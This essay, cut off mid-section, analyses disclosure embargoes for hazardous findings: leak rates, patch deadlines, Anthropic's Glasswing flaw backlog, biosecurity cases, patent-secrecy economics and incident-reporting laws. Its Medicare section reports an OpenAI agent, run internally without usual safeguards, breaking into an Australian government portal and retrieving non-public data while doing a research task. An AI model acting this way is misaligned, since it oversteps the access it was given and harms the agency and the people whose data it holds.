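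*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes, is the best-known attempt to estimate how often secrets get out. Grimes studied three large secrets that insiders had eventually exposed, including the NSA's mass surveillance programme, and put the chance that any one person would expose the secret at about four in a million per year. At that rate, a secret kept by 500 people would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking within 90 days. Anthropic's lattice review, which as far as anyone knows involved a much smaller group, became the subject of public rumour in about ten days.

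Grimes counted people who deliberately exposed large secrets, and he could not include secrets that are still safe. His estimate doesn't cover someone who posts a link too early or refuses to lie on a blog. In most of the cases here, nobody meant to reveal anything, so choosing trustworthy people is only part of preventing leaks during a waiting period.

To get better figures, somebody would have to record every embargo when it starts, including the planned release date and the number of people who know, and later note whether the finding leaked early. CERT/CC or another coordinator could do this for software with fairly little effort. Anthropic's hashed list of findings already supplies part of the record, because each entry is made before the flaw becomes public and stays on the list whether or not the finding leaks. Cryptography may never have enough cases to give a useful rate.

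## Whether defenders use the time

Even if a finding stays secret for the whole waiting period, the delay protects people only if somebody builds a defence in the meantime. The best evidence on whether defenders do this comes from software, where researchers often record when they report a flaw and when its maker repairs it.

### How deadlines affect repair

Before Google founded Project Zero in 2014, its researchers let each software maker decide when a flaw would become public. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes then took over six months, and that some flaws were never fixed.

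Makers have done much better under the 90-day deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day grace period for repairs that were nearly ready. Makers repaired 1,629 of these flaws (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the grace period. They did not repair the other 60 in time.

However, the share of flaws repaired within 90 days has hardly changed. Google (2015) gave the same figure, 85%, for the team's first 154 repaired flaws. Some makers also use most of the time they get. Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, found that Microsoft took 83 days on average to repair a flaw between 2019 and 2021, while Linux developers took 25. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month, which probably explains part of the difference. The average for all makers fell from 67 days to 52 over those three years, though the products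 the team examined may also have changed.

Repair times have improved little since then. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a public list that the team keeps up to date, shows that 57 reports from 2026 had been closed by 3 November, after an average of 48 days. Three of those took more than 90 days. Six other reports were overdue and still open, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

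Makers closed only 19 of the 57 flaws within 30 days, and 36 within 60. The shorter 30-day deadline that Silvanovich announced for 2028 is meant to make them faster. At their current pace, about two thirds of flaws like these would miss it.

These figures don't prove that deadlines speed up repair, because Project Zero has no comparable set of flaws without deadlines. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence. It uses records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that tracked software flaws, to compare how readily makers released patches before and after a flaw became public. After publication, a maker that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day. If the daily chance was 1% before publication, for example, it would be about 2.5% afterwards,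 and the chance of a patch within 30 days would rise from 26% to 53%.

That study measured the effect of publication itself, but it is also good evidence that threatening to publish after a deadline works. Makers also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had published, perhaps because its 45-day limit put pressure on them or because they took its reports more seriously.

Part of the improvement may come from engineers doing the same work in a different order, as software companies warned when Project Zero consulted them. Schoen had raised the same possibility in 2022, and Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline. If every finder set a deadline, no report would get this advantage.

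After writing a patch, developers must also release it to users. Schoen could measure these stages separately for three open-source browser projects. Chrome's developers took about 5 days to write a patch and another 25 to release it. For WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, the stages took 12 and 61 days. The new code was already public during the second stage, so for most of WebKit's 73 days anyone who read the changes could have learned of the flaw while users were still unprotected.

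Users then have to install the patch, and organisations are taking longer to do so. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, reports that the median time to patch rose by 11 days in a year. The earlier median was 32 days, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), so it is now about 43. Organisations also had many more urgent flaws to deal with than the year before.

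### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start with AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself and reported flaws to the maintainers. The organisations that searched their own code seem to have used the time much better than the open-source maintainers could.

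Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Companies using a different Anthropic tool on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Most partners have not published how many of their flaws they repaired, so outsiders must rely on indirect signs. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft patched a record 622 that month and credited AI for the increase. Both companies own the code they patch, employ the engineers who fix it and control the updates.

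Open-source maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had already given three reasons for the low number in its own update. The 90 days had barely started for many of the flaws, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and others were so overloaded that they had asked Anthropic to slow down.

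Maintainers took two weeks on average to repair the serious flaws they did fix. That figure is too low because it excludes flaws they had not yet repaired, but it suggests that 90 days is plenty of time to write one patch. The problem is the number of flaws they have to repair.

By 2 November the queue was much longer, according to figures from Anthropic:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
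| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a repair, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. This figure understates their speed, because many of the reports were new. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found about 2,300 reported flaws on Anthropic's public list in early September. Even if all 629 repairs were for those older reports, maintainers had repaired only about 27% of them. In the exposure model, the slow group had protected 19% of systems by day 90, so open-source maintainers seem closer to that group than to the fast one.

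Patrick Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has been one of the most critical observers of Glasswing. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 repairs, 15 of them new since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this figure covers only entries that Anthropic's list labels "fixed", while a higher count of 629 covers every repair that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. Garrity recorded the higher count as 421 in September, so by that measure maintainers had released 208 more repairs in two months. That is still a small number compared with the 11,813 possible flaws that the models added in the same period.

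Anthropic's backlog of overdue flaws also grew. In June VulnCheck found ten that Anthropic still had not published after the 90-day deadline. By late July there were more than 150, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). In November Anthropic granted the extra 30 days for overdue serious flaws but did not say how many flaws that covered.

Another delay occurs before the deadline starts. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet had the capacity to report many flaws that it and its partners have confirmed, so the people who could repair them don't know about them. In the exposure model, waiting without notifying anyone was worse than publishing at once. Garrity found 18 flaws on the list that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This was good for users, but it shows that others can discover a flaw while it waits for review.

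Anthropic has tried to clear the queue by skipping the review. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a free scanner that sends its findings straight to the maintainers of projects that sign up, who then have to check the findings themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 such reports that VulnCheck could see, rated six as minor, and had not yet judged the other nine.

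Severity ratings have not helped maintainers decide what to repair first. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude considered 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. In late October curl's maintainers stopped taking private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws. According to KIberblick, they blamed an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. People now have to report these flaws in public, so most curl flaws no longer have a waiting period.

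KIberblick runs a much smaller search. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have repaired 80% of them. It credits this to checking every flaw before reporting it and including proof. KIberblick has an interest in saying so, and the sample is small, but the explanation is plausible. A volunteer might spend a free evening finding out that three reported flaws aren't real, when the same time would have been enough to repair one well-documented flaw.

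### Attacks after publication

If defenders use a waiting period well, attackers should find few unprotected systems when it ends. Attack records are therefore another way to check whether defenders used the time, though they are harder to interpret than repair times.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied attacks that began before a flaw was public. They searched data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had arrived before publication. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before publication, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After publication, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

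A 90-day wait would therefore not have protected against a few capable attackers, who already had the flaws. But most attackers began attacking only after publication, so a defence finished by then could have stopped the great majority of attacks.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws published in full immediately with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that spread faster and reached more targets, although the total volume of attacks was no higher. The difference was larger when many flaws came out at the same time, possibly because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. If so, a year like 2026 is a bad time to publish without warning.

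Garrity's report covers 495 flaws for which VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation (use in a real attack) in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to the first known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attacks on about 23% of these flaws had begun on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025.

Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. He concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them.

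The 23% is a share of the flaws that attackers exploited, not of all flaws. Only about 1.4% of flaws published in that period had known attacks, so attackers were already exploiting roughly one in 300 published flaws by the time they came out. For those flaws, a longer wait would have given attackers more time without helping anyone who hadn't been told about them.

The median depends heavily on who keeps the list. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws had fallen from 8.5 days to 5. Exploitation appears to be getting faster on both lists, but a hospital will behave very differently if it plans for 80 days rather than 5.

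The median can also fall without attackers exploiting more flaws quickly. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication, against 194 a year earlier. The median may have fallen partly because attackers exploited fewer old flaws.

The 1.3% is also hard to interpret, because evidence of an attack often appears months later and many of these flaws had been public for a few weeks at most when Garrity counted them. The Next Web points out that Glasswing and its main rivals started only in April and May. Garrity's count stopped in June, so it leaves out the PHP flaws that attackers targeted in October. Like any such count, it also misses attacks that nobody noticed.

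A low rate could even mean that waiting worked. If makers patched most AI-found flaws before publication and users installed the patches, attackers would have had little reason to use the flaws. But the rate would also be low if the flaws had never been useful to attackers. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to compare flaws that had a patch on the day they became public with flaws of similar severity that did not.

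### Bird flu, botulism and DNA orders

Biologists have delayed hazardous findings much less often, but three cases show how differently people can spend the time.

In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, were preparing to publish experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. On 20 December a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials hoped to share the full papers privately with scientists and health agencies that needed them, but could not find a workable way to do so.

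Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a further delay. At the end of March, the advisory board changed its mind after reading revised versions. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

People used those six months to argue about publication, review laboratory safety and write the first US policy on dual-use research. Flu researchers also agreed to pause similar experiments, and the pause lasted about a year. These steps may well have been worthwhile, but nobody developed a vaccine or drug for the altered viruses in that time, so any danger from the details was about the same in June as in December. There was no way to share the papers privately, so no group had been given advance notice to start that work.

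The California scientists who withheld the sequence of their new botulinum toxin, type H, in October 2013 planned to publish it once an antitoxin was available. In mid-2015, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin against one of them worked.

The defence everyone was waiting for had therefore existed from the start, but some 20 months passed before a published test showed it. Such a test would be a sensible first use of any waiting period. It needs a second laboratory with access to the material, which the discoverers can arrange without publishing anything.

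The third case went much better. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous, such as the gene for a toxin. In October 2023 researchers at Microsoft began testing whether AI tools for designing proteins could be used to get around these checks. They found that the software often failed to recognise redesigned versions of known toxins. They worked entirely on computers and made no toxins.

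The Microsoft team privately told the makers of the screening software what it had found and worked with them on updates, much as a security researcher would with a software flaw. The makers sent the updates to DNA companies before *Science* published the study, by Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, on 2 October 2025. The updated software flagged about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work.

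The published paper leaves out the most sensitive data and code. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds them and decides who may see them after checking who is asking and why. This is a reasonable way to handle a good but incomplete repair, because anyone can read about the problem while the material that would help most in exploiting the remaining 3% stays restricted. But the updates can't help at companies that don't screen their orders, and screening is voluntary in much of the world.

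### What made the difference

Few of these delays failed because they were too short. The Microsoft team spent the roughly two years of its screening study working with people who could build the defence. The botulinum sequence stayed secret for nearly as long, but its discoverers did not use the time that way. No one who could build a defence received the H5N1 papers during their delay. Before agreeing to a delay, it is worth asking the discoverers who will work on a defence and what each person will do.

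Those people also need enough staff. Mozilla and the open-source maintainers received reports of flaws found by the same model. Mozilla repaired 271 of them in one version of its browser, while the volunteer maintainers asked for fewer reports. The PHP case suggests that outside help can close some of this gap, because a repair that had been stalled since 2024 was ready about two months after a coalition began helping.

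A fixed publication date also pushes software makers to repair flaws faster, at least when they have the staff. For over a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers reported flaws privately, often to large companies, and many repairs took six months or more. Many of those companies became faster once they had a fixed date. A deadline helps much less when the maker is a volunteer with hundreds of reports, who will miss it despite the pressure.

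Finally, the defence has to reach the people at risk. Screening companies could update their software for a limited number of DNA makers, and a browser can update itself. Replacing the cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found to be weak is harder, because thousands of organisations have to do it themselves, and many probably have nobody free for the work.

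## What waiting costs

While defenders prepare, researchers outside the notified group can't build on the finding and may spend months rediscovering it. Some people who could have protected themselves don't know they need to. Economists have measured part of this harm for patents, because a change in US law let them compare inventions that became public early with similar ones that stayed private for longer.

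### What earlier publication did for inventors

In 1999 Congress passed a law that moved to publishing patent applications at 18 months, starting with those filed from 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates opposed the change, writing to the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and slow the flow of new inventions.

The law created a natural experiment, an outside change that affects one group but not a similar one. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) uses 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 whose inventors had also applied for a European patent on the same invention. Since 1977, the European office had published applications after 18 months, so nothing changed for the European "twin". If the US patent did better relative to its twin after the law, the quality of the invention can't be the reason, because both patents describe the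 same one.

After the law, US patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents in the ten years following publication. The time from application to the first few citations fell by 25 to 29%. Some of that drop is almost automatic, since inventors rarely cite an application they can't see, but the ten-year count avoids this problem because it starts at publication. Companies did not cite their own patents significantly more often, which is what we would expect if the gain came from outsiders learning something new.

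Hegde and colleagues also found that very similar patents became less alike after the law, while related but more distant ones became more alike. Inventors apparently avoided what rivals had already claimed and borrowed more from neighbouring fields. Companies whose applications were published about 16 months earlier raised their research spending by 4%, so the laureates' fears seem to have been wrong.

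Hegde and colleagues (2023) estimate that the law brought publication forward by about a year and a half, down from two years in their working paper. Baruffaldi and Simeth's *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* (2020) compares applications from just before and after the law took effect and also finds that earlier publication helped knowledge spread.

Duplicated work is harder to observe, because people rarely report it. In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) measured some of it by counting rejected patent claims. When a patent examiner rejects a claim as not new or as obvious, the examiner names the earlier patent that blocks it. The researchers took about 17,400 US patents filed within a month of the change, by inventors who had not applied abroad, and counted how many later claims each one blocked. Patents filed after the change blocked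 10 to 13% fewer claims in the US and 5 to 10% fewer in Europe. Two other comparisons, one of them using European patents on the same inventions, found smaller falls of roughly 3 to 7%.

The best check on this result comes from inventors who asked to keep their applications private until the grant, as under the old rule. About 15% of those who filed only in the US did so. Lück and colleagues found no significant change in blocked claims for these inventors' patents.

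A blocked claim doesn't necessarily mean wasted research, though. An inventor who reads a rival's application may do the same work anyway and leave the claim out. In that case, the law saved lawyers and examiners some hours. If companies instead moved the money to new projects, it may have saved billions of dollars a year. The data don't show which is closer to the truth.

### Eleven thousand wartime secrets

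The secrecy orders of the Second World War are a closer match for hazardous findings, because the government imposed them on inventions it considered dangerous to disclose. The US patent office issued more than 11,000 orders, on about one in 25 applications, covering inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all of those still in force. How long an invention stayed secret therefore had little to do with the invention itself. One from 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one from June 1945 for a few months.

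Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared later citations of secret patents with those of other patents from the same year and technical field. Among inventors who held no government research contract, the gap was wider for patents that had been kept secret longer. Relative to the comparison patents, a secret patent from 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one later citation than a secret patent from 1940, which had waited longer. Applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern.

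The missing citations came mostly from inventions that would have followed three or four years later. After that the gap faded, so other inventors eventually found and used the secret work, but the country had lost a generation of follow-on inventions. Companies that received many secrecy orders also moved away from the affected fields and had not returned by 1960. Gross can't be sure whether they stopped inventing or only stopped patenting, but thinks they probably did less research, because small companies reacted most strongly and large ones could have switched to trade secrets more easily.

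Products based on secret patents also arrived late. Almost none of the new chemical terms from those patents appeared in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were as common there as terms from open patents.

The secrecy itself seems to have worked. Gross followed 1,143 new word stems from wartime patent titles through the text of other patents and Google's scanned books. Until 1945, stems from secret patents spread no faster than the rest. Their use then jumped and stayed high. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but foreign intelligence services could have learned about them without publishing anything. Wartime censorship and ordinary military secrecy also helped, so the orders were only partly responsible.

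### How far patents resemble hazardous findings

The main difference is the length of the wait. The 1999 law brought publication forward by 18 to 24 months, while most publication windows last 30 to 90 days. If the loss grows in proportion to the delay, a 90-day window would reduce the number of later inventions that cite a finding by about 2%, and a six-month embargo like Google DeepMind's would reduce it by about 4 or 5%. These estimates may be too low for AI, where downloadable models catch up with the best closed ones in about three months. Even if the true loss is several times larger, a short window does much less harm than a serious attack on web servers or hospitals.

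The patent studies also count all follow-on work as a benefit. But some of the people who build on a hazardous finding are attackers, and the wait is meant to slow them down. A paper describing a new attack on a cipher would help one reader design a stronger cipher and another extend the attack. Nobody has a good way to separate these two uses in a citation count.

The wartime secrecy orders probably did more harm than a ban on disclosure alone would have, because they also denied inventors a patent and often a market. When an AI researcher holds back a paper for a month, the researcher and the company usually keep the right to use the result.

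Gross's most encouraging finding is that secret patents held by companies with wartime government research contracts lost no measurable follow-on work. These companies could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so the people best placed to use an idea may have heard about it anyway. But the companies also had a customer who would keep paying, which may explain the result just as well. If sharing was the reason, notifying more people about delayed research would reduce the harm to science, though it would also make leaks more likely.

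The evidence on duplicated work applies better to AI research. A security researcher who doesn't know that somebody has already reported a flaw may spend weeks finding it again, and maintainers then have to read both reports. The duplicated work has some value, because the first finder can learn from a second report that the flaw won't stay secret much longer. But maintainers learn very little from a fifth report of the same flaw.

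### Safety reports that arrive after the product

The people waiting for findings about how an AI system fails or misbehaves may be the ones at risk. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. A six-page card followed three weeks later and a longer report in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

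In August, 60 UK lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. At an international summit in 2024, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to say whether outside bodies had taken part in testing. The lawmakers complained that the card contained little detail and that Google had refused to confirm whether government agencies had tested the model.

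Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. This answered the question about government testing five months late, but it didn't address the complaint about timing. Google had called the March release a "preview" and said a detailed technical report would come with the final version. The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. They have the better argument, because a person who relies on a preview for medical advice runs the same risk whatever the company calls it.

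This delay had no obvious security reason. Google wasn't waiting for anyone to finish a defence, and a model card doesn't normally contain instructions for an attack. Google could have moved the release date to allow time to write a good report. There is no sign that the missing report led to any particular harm, but businesses and officials had to decide how far to trust the model with little more than Google's benchmark scores to go on.

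Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Since January 2026, California law has required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a company could still try to argue that a preview doesn't count as deployment.

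### The Medicare portal

A more serious delay followed on 19 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

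Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

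The call to the Prime Minister's office came 92 days after the breach. OpenAI spent the first 54 days unaware of the breach or still looking for it, and the next 29 investigating before it told anyone in Australia. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government.

OpenAI could have avoided most of the 29 days. It said it had wanted to give a full account, but it now accepts that it should have passed on preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breaches and for its response to them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). In October, OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short"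 (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

Since Services Australia could still confirm the flaw in mid-September, the portal had presumably been open to attack the whole time. Only the agency could repair it, but OpenAI knew about the flaw for 29 days before the agency did, and the agency gained nothing from the wait. At the high rediscovery rate used earlier, one third in 90 days, somebody else would have had about a 12% chance of finding the flaw in that time. That rate comes from open-source software and may not fit a government website.

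It was reasonable for OpenAI to want to investigate first, because a company that reports every suspicion will send many false alarms, and busy security teams will start to ignore them. But two sentences naming the portal and the date would have been enough for the agency to take the portal offline. The agency's slowness is a separate problem. A warning needs to reach someone who will act on it, and an email to a public inbox at 2.42 in the morning is a poor way to ensure that.

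Some officials also wanted a delay. The released messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They had a fair reason to want a few days, since the flaw was still being fixed, but Australians whose data the portal might have exposed had no say in the delay.

### Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for this kind of report. New York's law, which largely follows California's, takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours where California normally allows 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

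The table shows how these limits would apply to the Medicare breach if each had covered it and OpenAI had learned of the breach on 12 August.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August | State officials |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | The EU's AI Office |
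| California | 15 days | 27 August | State officials |
| What OpenAI did | 29 days | 10 September | Services Australia |

OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines. But California's definition almost certainly excludes this breach, because it mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and the agent caused none of these. The EU's category for cybersecurity breaches comes closest to covering it. Even a report that met every deadline would have gone to officials in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels. None of these rules requires the developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into, which would be the most useful requirement for a breach like this.

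The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't cover the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A company that rarely checks its logs can discover an incident long after it happened and still report it on time. Under the EU code, developers submit a short first report and can add details later, which is a sensible way to handle the problem OpenAI described of not yet knowing the whole story.

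### What researchers give up

Researchers who agree to an embargo risk losing credit for their work. In the protein races discussed earlier, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that a team that lost was only slightly less likely to publish, but its paper was 18% less likely to appear in a leading journal and received about a fifth fewer citations. Structural biologists they surveyed expected a larger loss. Fear of coming second may therefore make researchers more reluctant to wait than the actual penalty justifies.

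The most painful case is probably that of James Ellis, who pioneered public-key cryptography at GCHQ. He died in November 1997, about a month before the agency made his work public. By then the researchers outside GCHQ who had found the same ideas were famous, and five of them later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

No survey seems to have asked researchers about embargoes on hazardous findings. The nearest evidence is a 1997 survey by David Blumenthal and colleagues of more than 2,000 US life scientists. About a fifth had delayed publishing some results by more than six months in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for patents, protecting a lead over competitors and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. A 90-day wait would not look extreme to these scientists, but most of them chose their delays, and a researcher whose employer imposes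 one may feel differently.

*Early Disclosure and Patent Value* (Kadowaki and Nagaoka, 2024) argues that early publication helps inventors seeking patents by establishing sooner that they came first. Scientists can get some of this benefit without publishing, by posting a hash of the finished paper or by having a journal log the date it received the paper.

Even with a date on file, researchers under an embargo can't present the work at a conference, use it openly in a job application or ask a stranger to check it for mistakes. This matters most for students and others on short contracts. A professor can easily wait three months, but a doctoral student who misses one round of job applications may have to wait a year for the next. Authors can avoid some of this by submitting the paper for confidential peer review during the embargo, as long as the reviewers accept the embargo too, and a supervisor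 can describe a student's work in general terms in a reference.

### Who bears the cost

When only a few specialists can build the defence and nobody else could do much with the details yet, delay mainly harms science at large. Most software flaws are like this. A website owner can't repair PHP, and a researcher who would have learned something from the flaw in August can usually learn it in October. A delay of a few weeks does very little harm, but the wartime orders suggest that a delay of several years can do a great deal.

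Waiting harms people outside the notified group from the first day if they could have protected themselves. With a warning, Services Australia could have shut down its portal, and a business could have given Gemini 2.5 Pro less sensitive work. A discoverer who wants more time to investigate findings like these should warn such people first.

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding details of cryptographic weaknesses, which hinders both the organisations that use the affected systems and cryptographers. The organisations know they should replace these systems, but without the details they can't judge which of their products are most at risk. As they finish replacing the old systems, secrecy will protect fewer people each month, but cryptographers will still be unable to study the method.

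## Who sets the clock and who is told first

The people who lose most from a delay rarely help decide how long it lasts. Four parties could make that decision: the discoverer, the maker of the affected product, an independent group of experts, or the state.

### The discoverer

Discoverers usually set the publication date themselves. They understand the finding best, and nobody else has to learn of it before they decide. An outside discoverer can also hold a slow company to a deadline, as Project Zero does.

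But discoverers have their own interests. An AI company that announces a dangerous discovery also advertises the model that made it, and a company that stays silent may be protecting its lead. When Anthropic gave extra time to flaws that were past its own deadline, nobody outside the company had to approve the extension.

A finding may have several discoverers, and they may disagree about whether to delay publication. If any of them can publish alone, and each judges separately whether to do so, the least cautious one decides for everybody. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this kind of problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse.

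Suppose five teams have found the same method, which should not be published, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With 20 teams, it is 88%. These figures assume that the teams make their mistakes independently. Teams that read the same papers and consult the same AI models will tend to make the same mistakes, which would bring the 41% closer to 10%.

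The curse affects dates as well. If five teams would like to wait 14, 30, 45, 90 and 180 days, everyone gets 14.

If the five teams decided by majority vote, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall below 1%. Giving each team a veto would reduce that chance further, but it would also block many papers that should be published. If each team has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to such a paper, at least one team will block it 41% of the time.

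Bostrom and his colleagues advise people in this position to find out what the others think and to give the group's view more weight than their own. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this when they issued a joint statement about the weaknesses they had found. But a team often doesn't know who else has its finding, and asking around can leak it.

### The maker of the affected product

The maker knows how long a repair will take and which customers need it most. But when makers chose the publication date, many repairs took more than six months, so few security researchers would now let them choose it alone.

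There may be no maker to ask about a weakness in a cipher. The nearest equivalent in the US is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards for cryptography. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST's only statement after the government's warning of 2 December named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the undisclosed findings.

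Bitcoin has no company behind it, and its users have to agree on any major change. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's quantum computing team, estimates that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both exposed to a future quantum attack and dormant, often because the owners have lost their keys. Nobody can move those coins to a safer system, so discoverers who agreed to wait until every affected system was fixed would never publish.

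### An independent expert group

Independent experts can judge a finding that they didn't make and that doesn't threaten a product of their own. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), launched in November 2026, is the first body of this kind for AI discoveries in cryptography. Its 21 members, mostly professors in the US and Europe, serve in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a break, how to communicate with the people it affects, and how to make cryptography more resilient.

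In its first statement, on Anthropic's lattice results, CIRG reassured people but also said it expected other researchers to improve the attack soon. It advised users to choose the highest security level they could support and to combine systems based on different mathematics, and it urged NIST to standardise more alternatives.

Few people can judge results like these, and many of them have a stake in the outcome. One CIRG member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both lattice standards the group was assessing. Another, Dan Boneh of Stanford, co-wrote the Google paper on cryptocurrencies. Neither fact suggests that the assessment was biased, and Anthropic published its papers the same day, so anyone could check the assessment. If a finding stayed secret, outsiders would have to trust the group.

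Knodel defends the group against the criticism that its launch fed the rumours, arguing that people mistook a sign of good coordination for evidence of a catastrophe. This is fair, but the group could have avoided some of the trouble by launching in a quieter month and leaving the word "Forthcoming" off its website.

A more lasting problem is that the group depends on the companies. Anthropic chose which members to brief and when to publish. As Otto noted at the launch, the group's website doesn't explain how it picks incidents or whether it has any formal authority. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know about the undisclosed weaknesses are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak out. Experts in that position have a reason not to annoy whoever briefs them.

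An expert group might be most useful if it alone could extend a deadline. The discoverer would announce a publication date, and anyone who wanted a longer delay would have to persuade the group, a few independent people who would publish their reasons afterwards. The group would then need to see only the disputed findings, which would limit leaks.

### The state

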